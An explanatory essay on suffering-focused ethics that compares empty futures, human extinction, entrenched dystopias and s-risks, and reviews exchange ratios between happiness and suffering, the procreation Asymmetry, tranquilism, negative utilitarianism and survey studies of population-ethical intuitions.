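# Suffering-Focused Ethics: When Is a Future Worse Than Human Extinction?

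## The futures being compared and the views at issue

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. Philosophers have argued about such views since the 1950s, and over the last decade or so the views have shaped a small field of research on the far future. Many people who hold them conclude that a world full of people can be worse than a world with nobody in it.

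In the first of two possible futures, no human, animal or sentient machine exists after some date. In the second, ten billion people live under a regime that nobody can remove, all of them in pain or fear from birth to death, and so do their descendants for a million years. Nearly every theory that ranks worlds by how their inhabitants fare implies that the second future is worse. The comparison gets harder as more people in the second future live well. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and who thinks the good lives are as good as the bad ones are bad, will prefer the second future once more than half its people live well. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight will prefer it only once more than ten in eleven do. Some people will prefer the first future as long as anyone in the second is in agony.

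### Empty futures, extinction, dystopia and s-risk

An *empty future* contains no sentient beings, meaning beings that can feel. Its value is zero by convention, since there is nobody for whom things could go well or badly. A value of zero doesn't mean that it makes no difference whether the future is empty. Someone who thinks that art or knowledge matters for its own sake can add that value to the inhabited futures, which lowers the empty future's value relative to theirs.

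*Extinction* here means the event of humanity dying out, which is different from an empty future. It would kill everyone then alive, more than eight billion people if it happened today, and a comparison with an empty future alone leaves out those deaths. It may also not leave the future empty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes extinction risks as ones that eliminate experience entirely, which is true only if animals and any machine minds vanish too. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay attacking the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, discusses the case of machine minds. It reports that Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes separated "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life from Earth of any kind, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If people die out and blissful AIs inherit the cosmos, the loss is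 enormous in terms of hx-risk but negligible in terms of x-risk. If the AIs are wretched instead, human extinction has led to something far worse than an empty future.

An *entrenched dystopia* is a very bad social order, such as a world dictatorship, that lasts indefinitely because nothing can dislodge it. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, neighbours invaded or money ran out, and a dystopia counts as entrenched only if none of these would end it. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British research charity, uses the broader term "persistent state" for a condition of the world that, once reached, lasts for a very long time, if not forever.

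An *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, but definitions differ on how to measure that scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the future suffering that one expects and could do something about. Max Daniel, in a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), instead requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The two definitions can classify the same event differently. If one already expects 10³⁰ miserable beings whom one could help, an event that adds another 10²⁵ increases the total by only a thousandth of one per cent. That increase barely counts as significant under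 Althaus and Gloor's definition, but the event is clearly an s-risk under Daniel's. Daniel's definition is better for ranking futures because its threshold is fixed, so a future doesn't change category when someone's forecast does.

Unlike entrenchment, which concerns how long a bad order lasts, s-risk concerns how much suffering there is. The million-year dictatorship above would contain roughly 10¹⁴ lives if people live for around eighty years, about a thousand times as many people as have ever been born. It would involve far more suffering than humans have experienced to date. Whether it would involve far more than all suffering on Earth to date depends on how one counts animals, which have been living and dying for hundreds of millions of years, and a dystopia confined to one planet might fall short. An s-risk does not require a dictator, or even a society that its own citizens would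 recognise as bad.

Althaus and Gloor illustrate the last point with a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They class the event as an s-risk. The unhappy beings outnumber today's human population by more than a quadrillion to one, but there are ten billion happy beings for each of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and this civilisation has kept nearly all of its potential. If every life has the same intensity, turning the 10²⁵ unhappy beings into happy ones would raise total welfare by only about two parts in ten billion. The event is therefore an s-risk but not an existential risk, except in the very weak sense that it slightly reduces the civilisation's potential.

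It is also an s-risk, but on most ways of weighing happiness against suffering, the future would still be better than an empty one. When the happiness and suffering are equally intense, a person would prefer the empty future only if they gave suffering more than ten billion times the weight of happiness, or thought no amount of happiness could make up for such suffering.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* instead treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk. Daniel's talk started from the same idea, but its published version notes an exception. Someone might think that humanity's full potential could include astronomical suffering, for instance in a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. They would consider that outcome an s-risk but not an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor's classification seems more accurate, because whether a civilisation fulfils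 its potential is a separate question from whether it contains vast suffering.

### Three claims that sound alike

People say of a bad future that it would be "worse than extinction" or "as bad as extinction", and what they mean varies. They may mean any of these:

- The future is worse than an empty one.
- The future is nearly as great a loss as extinction.
- Someone may act to bring extinction about in order to avoid it.

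Scores help to separate them, with the best achievable future at 100 and the empty future at 0. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), in *No easy eutopia*, use gambles to give such scores meaning. The best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. Their zero point is near-term extinction, which matches the empty future only if no other minds survive and one sets aside the deaths extinction would involve.

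The same method can also give futures negative scores. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed empty future and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best future and a 25% chance of permanent misery. If the empty future scores 0 and the best future scores 100, permanent misery must score −300 for the gamble to average 0.

On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 100, a small, pleasant, stagnant world might score 1. People there live decent lives, but the civilisation never achieves more than a hundredth of what it could have. Measured from the best future, extinction loses 100 points, the stagnant world 99 and permanent misery 400. The stagnant world is therefore nearly as great a loss as extinction, but it is still better than extinction because its score is above zero. Calling it "almost as bad as extinction" describes how far it falls short of the best future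 and does not imply that its inhabitants would be better off unborn.

The mistake is easy to make because Bostrom's definition covers both the stagnant world and the miserable one, since each permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor call the definition "unfortunate" for this reason. The grouping makes sense for someone comparing every future with the best possible one, because nearly everything is lost in both cases, but it doesn't help decide whether a future is worth having at all. A contribution to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) makes the related point that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher, even though its joys would be real.

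Even if an empty future is less bad than a miserable one, it does not follow that anyone may bring about extinction. The first claim ranks outcomes, while the second is about whether a person may kill billions of people, most of whom want to live, on the basis of a forecast that might be wrong. Althaus and Gloor think that s-risks deserve priority over extinction risks for people with suffering-focused values, but they urge those people to cooperate closely with people working to prevent extinction and not to fight their efforts.

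Some people accept human extinction, but they are not mainly the ones who worry about suffering. *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarians who want to maximise happiness might sacrifice humanity for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. The essay cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to humans, and about 5% because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates in a hostile essay, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the prominent utilitarians it names would endorse extinction. Still, they are enough to show that some people accept extinction for the sake of happiness rather than to prevent suffering. It is also possible to rank a hellish future below an empty one while opposing every step towards extinction.

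### From Popper to the s-risk researchers

The modern debate goes back to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), an attack on totalitarian thinking written during the Second World War. Popper held that suffering "makes a direct moral appeal" for help, and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He also had political reasons for giving priority to suffering, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. He thought that governments that try to make people happy impose their own idea of happiness and excuse present misery as necessary for a later paradise. He also thought people could agree more easily that poverty, war and disease are evils than on what happiness consists of. He proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with that of the least avoidable suffering for all.

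R. N. Smart named the principle in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply in the journal *Mind*, and objected that it would oblige a ruler with a painless doomsday weapon to use it. The encyclopedia wrongly credits Popper with the name. Smart admitted that the example does not quite work against Popper, who had also proposed two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Toby Ord reports in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper said he had meant only a rule of thumb for public policy, never a criterion of right action. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, later agreed that a charitable reader should not take Popper for a negative utilitarian in that sense.

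Ord says that this more or less ended the academic debate, and that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported the view. He wrote his essay because he kept meeting people who did in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money. Some of them had begun to apply the priority of suffering to the very long term. Althaus and Gloor trace the term "s-risk" essentially to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik, and their 2016 article and Daniel's 2017 talk introduced it to a wider audience. By then the subject had changed. Popper wanted a guide for governments dealing with existing misery, and Smart tested it on a ruler's single decision. The s-risk writers ask which possible futures contain the most suffering and how to make those futures less likely, an aim one can share without being a negative utilitarian.

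Two organisations now do most of the work under this heading. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, which began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. It changed its name in March 2020 because it considered the old one "confusing and grandiose" for so small a group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The staff kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. According to its *About us* page, the organisation's work is based on the view that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. It holds this view as part of a pluralist outlook that strongly emphasises cooperation.

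The Center on Long-Term Risk's research is now almost entirely about AI. One team, as its *Summer Update 2026* describes, studies how AI models come to take on particular personalities, and has recently narrowed its focus to malevolent ones. Another works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than the original way would have. According to the update, a severe staff shortage is holding back the bargaining work.

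Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020. It develops the case for suffering-focused views and studies what follows from them in practice. The center's *About us* page lists avoiding astronomical amounts of intense suffering as its main priority. Its staff give equal weight to suffering no matter who feels it or when, including the suffering of wild animals, invertebrates and possible artificial minds. They also stress cooperation, because escalating conflict is a plausible way for a very bad future to come about.

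### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Views about the long-term future can also be classified by their practical priorities. A view is *downside-focused* if, given what we know about the world, its holders should give priority to preventing very bad futures, and *upside-focused* if they should give priority to securing very good ones. The classification therefore depends on facts as well as values.

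Althaus and Gloor argue that reducing extinction risk is good by your own values only if you expect the future's ratio of happiness to suffering to be greater than the ratio at which you would trade one for the other. Suppose you require a hundred units of happiness to make up for one of suffering. Then you should want humanity to survive if you expect a ratio of a million to one, as some prominent effective altruists privately have, but not if you expect ten to one. Althaus and Gloor think a million to one is far too high, though they agree that the ratio is probably greater than one. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could also be downside-focused if they think the worst futures are much easier to prevent than the best ones are to bring about.

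Both camps include people who think that some futures are worse than none. Ord rejects every form of negative utilitarianism and treats happiness and suffering as symmetrical in theory, but that symmetry is enough to give a world of unrelieved misery negative value. Many people make the same judgement on a smaller scale when they say, as Daniel does of hens in battery cages, that it would be better not to bring a creature into existence for such a life. The exceptions are views on which conscious existence is precious whatever it is like. Smart tentatively suggested one in a footnote, writing that it might be wrong to deprive the unborn of experience because experience is so remarkable in itself, but he called the metaphysics of this feeling odd.

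The difference between most upside-focused and most downside-focused people is therefore how readily they would count a mixed future as worth having. This depends largely on how much happiness, if any amount, they think can make up for a given amount of suffering.

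## Choosing how much suffering counts against happiness

The simplest way to say how much happiness makes up for suffering is to give a number. Add up all the happiness in a future and call it H, add up all the suffering and call it S, and give the future the score

V = H − kS

The *exchange ratio*, k, is the number of units of happiness it takes to balance one unit of suffering. Classical utilitarians, who want the largest surplus of happiness over suffering, set k at 1. Anyone who sets it higher holds a *weighted view*, which some writers call weak negative utilitarianism. An empty future scores zero. If the happy lives in a populated future are as intense as the unhappy ones, that future scores above zero when more than k/(k + 1) of its people are happy. That share is three quarters when k is 3 and just over 99% when k is 100.

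People with stricter views hold that happiness cannot make up for suffering. They disagree about why, but most agree that no future, however joyful, is better than an empty one.

### The weighted view

The weighted view, on which happiness counts but suffering counts for more, gets most of its appeal from small trade-offs. Brian Tomasik describes several in Reducing Suffering's *Is my suffering focus a bias*. Tomasik thinks it wrong to give Bob a mild headache for a minute so that Alice can enjoy an ice cream she wasn't craving. Giving Bob the headache to spare Alice two minutes of the same pain seems fine, so the objection can't only be to harming Bob for Alice's sake. But Tomasik would let one person stub a toe to give a couple an extra week of joyful honeymoon, though without feeling strongly about it. Someone who holds the weighted view can agree with all three judgements.

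The drawback of a weighted view is that it can contradict people's judgments of their own lives. Suppose a woman judges that her life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, and she is glad to have lived it. With k at 2, her life scores 60 − 80 = −20, which on this view means the world would have been better without it.

Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, reach similar conclusions without a fixed ratio. One can model their view by passing each person's lifetime welfare, w, through a curve that flattens as welfare rises, such as 1 − e^(−w/50). A life at −10 then weighs about 1.2 times as much as a life at +10, while a life at −100 weighs about 7.4 times as much as a life at +100. The ratio grows with intensity, which fits many people's sense that torture is harder to outweigh with happiness than a headache is. But prioritarianism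 doesn't specify how sharply the curve should bend, so prioritarians must still choose a curve.

### Why nobody can read k off experience

Measuring k would require units of happiness and suffering that are the same size. Tomasik lists some ways to get them, such as asking people how intense an experience was, measuring the brain activity it involves, or observing what animals will put up with to get or avoid it. Each method gives a scale, but none shows that a unit of suffering on that scale is as large as a unit of happiness.

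Trade-offs cannot separate k, the weight on suffering, from the size of the units, although they look like the most promising method. If a unit of pain is whatever someone will accept in return for a unit of pleasure, then k equals 1 for that person by definition. More generally, raising k has the same effect as measuring pain in smaller units. Someone who rates an hour of torture at −100 and sets k at 10 ranks futures the same way as someone who rates it at −1,000 and sets k at 1. The two could disagree about whether suffering deserves extra weight and still agree on every choice.

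In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus doubts that objective units exist, and warns that a ratio means little unless we know which experiences it compares. His example is Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for a single flourishing hour. Her ratio looks enormous in the first case and tiny in the second. Tomasik's own ratios vary as widely. He thinks a hundred people enjoying mild pleasure can outweigh one person in mild pain, but that it would take something like billions of years of happiness to outweigh a minute of burning alive, if any amount could.

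A person's answer also depends on when they are asked. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes a small pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger prompted students by phone at random moments to say whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger admits that the data are too thin to prove much. Still, people who call their lives good as a whole may not feel that way about most of the moments in them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) similarly considers a deal in which a week of torture is followed by decades of bliss. The person would almost certainly want to cancel the deal during the torture, might endorse it years later, and might change their mind again during a second week of torture.

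The range of possible experience may also be wider than anyone has lived through. Human nerves limit the worst pain and the best pleasure known today, and an artificial mind might exceed both. A value of k based on comparing torture with falling in love would then cover only the middle of the range.

Althaus suggests giving up on absolute values and comparing people with each other. Researchers could put thirty dilemmas to a few hundred people and rank their answers to each. If the people who demand the most happiness in one dilemma also tend to do so in the others, the answers reflect a stable difference in values, even though no single number expresses it.

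### Counting happy new lives as neutral

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Most people who agree with him still think it is bad to create miserable people. The view that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral, is called *the Asymmetry*.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a story about two planets to argue that reducing suffering matters more than creating happy beings. One planet has a thousand miserable beings and the other is empty. A traveller can either give the thousand the means to live happily or fill the empty planet with a million happy beings. Many people would help the thousand, although the other choice creates a thousand times as many happy lives. If the choice is instead between letting a thousand happy beings become miserable and creating a million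 miserable ones, almost everyone would choose the smaller number of miserable beings, regardless of who already exists. The story shows that people feel more strongly about helping existing beings than about creating happy ones. It doesn't show that creating happy beings has no value, since someone could feel a special duty to the thousand and still think the million worth creating.

David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), which argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He compares existing with never existing in four parts:

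| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good, though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad, since nobody misses it |

Benatar thinks never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, and that existing has no real advantage with respect to pleasure, because a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. On this view, never existing is better than even a long and delightful life with one pinprick in it. As evidence, he notes that we are sad to learn that people on a far-off island are suffering, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one. Critics reply that he treats absent pain and absent pleasure unevenly. If the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody for whom it is good, the absence of pleasure could also be bad when there is nobody for whom it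 is bad.

Many defenders of the Asymmetry want to avoid Benatar's conclusion. *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (Aaron, 2022) summarises an answer from the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that the good things in a life can justify creating it despite the bad things, without being reasons to create it. They are like a shock absorber, which weakens a jolt but doesn't push the car anywhere. On this view, a couple may have a child who will probably be happy, but they may also decide not to.

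The word "neutral" raises a harder problem, which Hilary Greaves sets out in *Population Axiology* (2017), following an argument by John Broome. Suppose a couple can remain childless (A), have a child whose life is good, say at +50 (B), or give the same child an even better life, at +80 (C), and their choice affects nobody else. If adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, then B and C are each exactly as good as A, so they are as good as each other. But C is better than B, because it is better for the child and worse for no one. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, identifies this kind of conflict, between intuitions about new people and rankings that are complete and transitive, as a key source of difficulty in population ethics. A complete ranking can compare any two populations. A ranking is transitive if, whenever one population is at least as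 good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

The usual way to avoid the contradiction is to give up completeness and say that a world with the extra happy person is neither better nor worse than the world without, nor exactly as good. But this kind of neutrality can cancel out real harms. Let A be an empty future and B a future of a million people at +50, and suppose that neither is better than the other. In C, the million people live at +60 and one further person lives at −50. Anyone who thinks that ten extra units for each of a million people can make up for one miserable life will rank C above B. A then cannot be better than C, because it would also be better than B. So a believer in the Asymmetry who gives up completeness and accepts that trade can't say that the empty future is better than C, even though C adds only lives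 that count as neutral and one that counts as bad.

Some philosophers have tried to build the Asymmetry into a theory of right action instead. According to moral actualism, an act is permissible if no alternative would have been better for the people who actually exist. A couple therefore wrong an actual person if they create a miserable child, but wrong nobody if they decline to create a happy one. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) test this idea on Wilma, whose genetic disease would make any child of hers miserable unless she first took a cure that would leave her much worse off. Without a child, her welfare is 10. If she has her daughter Pebbles without the cure, Wilma's welfare is 12 and Pebbles's is −1. If she takes the cure and has Pebbles, Wilma's welfare is 2 and Pebbles's is 10.

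The theory implies that Wilma acts wrongly if she has no child, even though remaining childless seems obviously permissible. She would then be the only actual person involved, and she would have been better off with a welfare of 12. If she has a miserable Pebbles, their total welfare is 11 when it could have been 12, so she acts wrongly again. Her only permissible option is to take the cure and have a happy child at great sacrifice to herself, which is the kind of duty the Asymmetry was supposed to rule out. Campbell and Kaczmarek show that the other theories of this type in the literature have the same problem. They think theories of other kinds can still capture the Asymmetry, although these face difficulties of their own.

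### Happiness as freedom from craving

Under the Asymmetry, happiness can still be good for people who already exist. *Tranquilism*, which Lukas Gloor developed from Buddhist ideas at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives happiness a smaller role. On this view, a moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, meaning no felt need for something in the experience to change. Pleasure is useful because it removes boredom, thirst, worry and longing, and someone who has none of these lacks nothing.

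Gloor asks readers to imagine a thousand Buddhist monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse and kill them in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but someone could press a button to release a harmless gas that would make their last minutes euphoric. Pressing it seems kind but hardly urgent, and most people would feel little regret if they used the time to relieve a mild pain somewhere else. The case has no parallel for suffering, because nobody thinks that turning a thousand people's mild discomfort into agony is a small matter.

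The example supports a difference in urgency better than it supports tranquilism itself. If pressing the button had no downside, most people would probably press it, but someone who thinks contentment can't be improved on has no reason to. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that people have long-term goals as well as momentary cravings, and that a world of nothing but contentment would leave those goals unsatisfied. It leaves open how to combine goals and cravings.

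Several related views also define a good life by what is missing from it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that a satisfied preference is no better than a preference that never existed, so only the number of unsatisfied preferences matters. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes Epicurean views on which all pleasure is either the removal of a disturbance, as in joy, or the calm of having none. If any of these views is applied to whole futures, no future can have a value above zero. A galaxy of perfectly contented people is then no better than an empty one, and it is worse if one of them has a single passing itch.

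### Minimising suffering

A strict negative utilitarian ranks futures only by their total suffering and prefers whichever has less, so no future is better than an empty one. Unlike a tranquilist, a negative utilitarian can agree that bliss is a positive and wonderful state, but holds that it can't compensate for anyone's pain.

Vinding defends such views by asking how happiness could make up for suffering. People often say that the joy of some outweighs the misery of others, but that joy does not make the miserable feel any better, and Vinding finds that defenders of outweighing rarely explain what it consists of or why it is justified. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the problem with a beach example. Someone who crosses hot sand to swim in the sea thinks the pain is worth it. Now suppose the same person controls a computer that can create conscious moments, and can devote 10% of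 it to isolated moments of burning feet and 90% to isolated moments of happy swimming. No moment includes any memory or anticipation of another. It is much less clear that running this program is worth it, because no one who suffers in it gets to swim.

The beach example suggests that pain is worth bearing partly because of what it leads to in the sufferer's own life. But it also separates happiness from anticipation, memory and purpose, which people value as well, so it may make the swimming look worse than it is. The conclusion is also very hard to accept, because it implies that one stubbed toe would make a future of trillions of blissful people worse than no future at all. Even Tomasik, who is deeply concerned with suffering, accepts that enough happiness can outweigh a stubbed toe. Many others do too, and give absolute priority only to suffering above some threshold of severity.

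### Rights, duties and diminishing returns

Some people who give priority to suffering don't add up welfare at all. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher, and Magnus Vinding describe moral views that centre on a duty to minimise suffering but include other duties and rights, among them rights that protect people's lives and autonomy. They note that on other views, being considerate, patient and incorruptible matters along with the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a more modest idea, "minimal morality", whose supporters take no position on what any population is worth. They hold that we have a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of terrible outcomes for others whom no benefit would compensate. These views can help someone decide what to work on, but they are less useful for ranking futures, since a rule against causing misery needn't imply how much misery would make a world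 worse than an empty one.

Another approach assumes that good things have diminishing returns and suffering does not, so the millionth happy planet may add less value than the first, while every miserable planet is equally bad. Suppose the value of happiness is the square root of its amount, and suffering counts in full. A world with 10,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering scores 100 − 10 = 90. If the same world were a thousand times larger, with the same mix, it would score about 3,160 − 10,000, far below zero. Someone with these values could be glad that today's Earth exists but dread a cosmic civilisation with the same mix of happiness and suffering.

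### Whether pain only seems stronger

Much of the support for these views comes from the fact that the worst pains seem much more intense than the best pleasures. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested in 2012 that evolution explains this difference. An animal loses all its future offspring to a deadly injury but gains only a few from one mating, so natural selection favored making the injury hurt more than the mating pleases. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as the pain of torture. On this reading, the difference is an accident of our nervous systems that better technology could undo, so it doesn't morally justify setting k high.

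Tomasik accepts most of the factual part of this argument. He agrees that artificial minds probably could feel bliss as intense as agony, as measured by their brain processes or by the trades they would make, so greater intensity is not a reason to expect suffering to dominate the future. But he denies that this should change what he values. Shulman replies that a person who had felt both extremes would weigh suffering less heavily against happiness. Tomasik doubts that this person's opinion should count for more than his own. Someone who had felt an overwhelming urge to make paperclips might also care about paperclips afterwards, but few people would take that as evidence that paperclips are valuable.

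He also points out that the same explanation undermines values that most people want to keep. Animals benefit from getting bored and seeking variety, which probably explains why people recoil from a universe full of identical blissful minds. Yet few people conclude that variety is worthless. Even caring about happiness is a product of evolution.

This defence protects Tomasik's view from refutation, but it gives nobody else a reason to share it, because a person with any values could use it. The other reading, that suffering and happiness differ in kind, needs evidence that doesn't depend on extremes. The monks and Bob's headache provide some, since Bob's pain is no more intense than Alice's pleasure. But evolution may have made people overreact to small harms too, so even these cases aren't entirely reliable evidence. Shulman's argument is strongest against someone whose only reason for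 a large k is that no pleasure they can imagine compares with being burned alive, and much weaker against someone who would still refuse the trade if both experiences were mild.

### What people say when asked

In 2022 a team of psychologists and philosophers tried to find out how ordinary people make these trades. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, report nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans pictured either a world of 1,000 people, each extremely happy or extremely unhappy, or a world in which everyone had the same mixture of both states. They then said what percentage of the people, or of the time, would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The researchers compared the happiness to falling in love and the unhappiness to being tortured. Two further experiments, with 356 and 278 people,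 varied the intensities. The averages for populations were:

| How the researchers described the two states | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love; like torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Both extreme, on a scale from −100 to +100 | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering, same scale | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering, same scale | 61.9% | 1.6 |
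| Both mild, same scale | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Both mild, and exactly equal in intensity | 61.8% | 1.6 |

For the last row, the researchers told participants that someone who had an hour of each experience would find the two hours together exactly neutral. They excluded the four people who rejected this premise. The rest still wanted, on average, about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. Answers about a single life were almost the same as those about populations, at 75.0% in the first experiment and 60.4% in the last.

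The middle rows show why the right-hand column shouldn't be read as a set of values for k. On the scale that participants saw, a mildly happy person is at about +1 and an extremely unhappy one at −100, so a classical utilitarian would want a hundred mildly happy people for each extremely unhappy one. Participants wanted 4.5, which taken literally implies a k of about 0.05. Their answers for extreme happiness and mild suffering imply a k of about 160. Participants evidently didn't calculate with the scale, and seem instead to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people, adjusted somewhat for intensity.

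When the two states were equally intense, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would. The average was 62% because others wanted much more happiness.

In an evaluation for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, the economist and ethicist Stijn Bruers suggests that the wording of the question may explain the rest of the asymmetry. People may want a clear margin of happiness before they call a world "overall positive". They might also want a clear margin of misery before they call a world overall negative, which would make the two answers symmetrical, but no one seems to have asked them that second question.

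Questions about acting produce much higher ratios than questions about judging. A comment on the team's own summary, *The psychology of population ethics*, reports a pilot study in which 172 people could press a button to create a world with ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant required 1,000 happy people, or a hundred for each sufferer. In an earlier pilot, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman offered 14 people a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and 13 said that no number of people would change their minds. A reluctance to cause harm probably explains part of the gap, and that reluctance tells us little about which worlds are better.

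Survey results give the Asymmetry less support. In one experiment, 157 people rated how much better or worse a world of a million neutral people would become with one extra person, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so the gain was about as large as the loss. In another experiment, with 369 people, the gain and loss were again about equal, whether the world began with ten billion people or with none. Spears had earlier found something similar when he asked two groups, of 232 and 186 people, what should matter to a couple considering a third child. About 74% of each group thought a child's happy life was an ethical reason to have it and a miserable life a reason not to. Only 12.5% of the first group and 15.1% of the second gave answers that fitted the Asymmetry.

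Aaron doubts that Spears measured what he meant to. A happy child would delight its parents and siblings, and news that the child will be happy also removes the worry that it won't, which isn't the same as giving a reason to create it. In two of Spears's other studies, which used a sliding scale for the child's quality of life, at most about 47% of people counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child. The empty-world version in the study by Caviola and colleagues answers part of Aaron's objection, because a person added to an empty world can't make anybody else happy.

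Participants gave equal weight to adding a happy person and adding a miserable one, yet wanted three happy people for every miserable one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a change differently from a finished world. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thinks some of the results look contradictory. Another experiment in the series, with 789 people, again suggests an asymmetry. Participants preferred smaller unhappy civilisations to larger ones at every size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but one billion happy people to ten billion, even though they had accepted that neither civilisation had any problem with resources or overcrowding. These answers fit diminishing returns to happiness better than they fit any fixed k. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case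 outcomes* concludes that ordinary opinion, too, gives priority to avoiding futures with vast numbers of miserable people.

Nobody appears to have replicated the study. Reinstein searched for follow-up work, found none, and recommends repeating the questions with different wording and samples from around the world. The second evaluator, who is anonymous, makes the deeper objection that the average of many conflicting moral positions may not be a position anyone holds. In one experiment, fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness.

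Even so, Contestabile, in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies the survey's asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for humanity. The method requires choosing a point on the report's zero-to-ten scale below which a life counts as bad, and, as Vinding remarks, the scale has no negative scores. The total depends at least as much on where one puts that point as on k.

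### The case for equal weight

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the Asymmetry loses its appeal on reflection, and that symmetrical principles explain what is right about it. Nobody has a duty to have children, but that doesn't show that a happy life has no value. Raising a child is so demanding that parents could have a real reason to do it and still be free to decline, much as people are free not to donate a kidney. If we set aside the burden on parents, it seems odd to count a life of misery as a reason against creating someone but not count a life of joy as a reason in favor.

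Defenders of the Asymmetry answer that there are different types of reasons. Jake Earl, in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, limits the claim to reasons that can require someone to act, not reasons that only justify or commend an act. One can then admire a couple for having a happy child without thinking they were required to have one. This is a good answer about duties but a weaker one about which future is better, since an act can be commendable because its result is better.

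William MacAskill applies the case to whole civilisations in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He rejects neutrality about happy lives, partly because of the inconsistency in Broome's argument, and concludes that a future full of people with good enough lives is better than none. He also cites the finding that people are as positive about a new happy life as they are negative about a new unhappy one. Vinding replies in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that popular opinion supports significant asymmetries, and the results on whole populations and on size are evidence for his view. But the finding MacAskill cites is real and counts against the Asymmetry.

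Another argument for symmetry, which once persuaded Vinding, appeals to consistency. If a happy person's death is bad because it means less happy life in the world, then failing to create a happy person is bad for the same reason. Vinding now thinks that death is bad because it involves suffering and thwarts plans and preferences, and that someone who never exists has no plans or preferences to thwart. This avoids the conclusion, but it requires denying that the joy a young person loses by dying is part of what makes the death bad. Many people will find that harder to accept than the claim that new happy lives have value.

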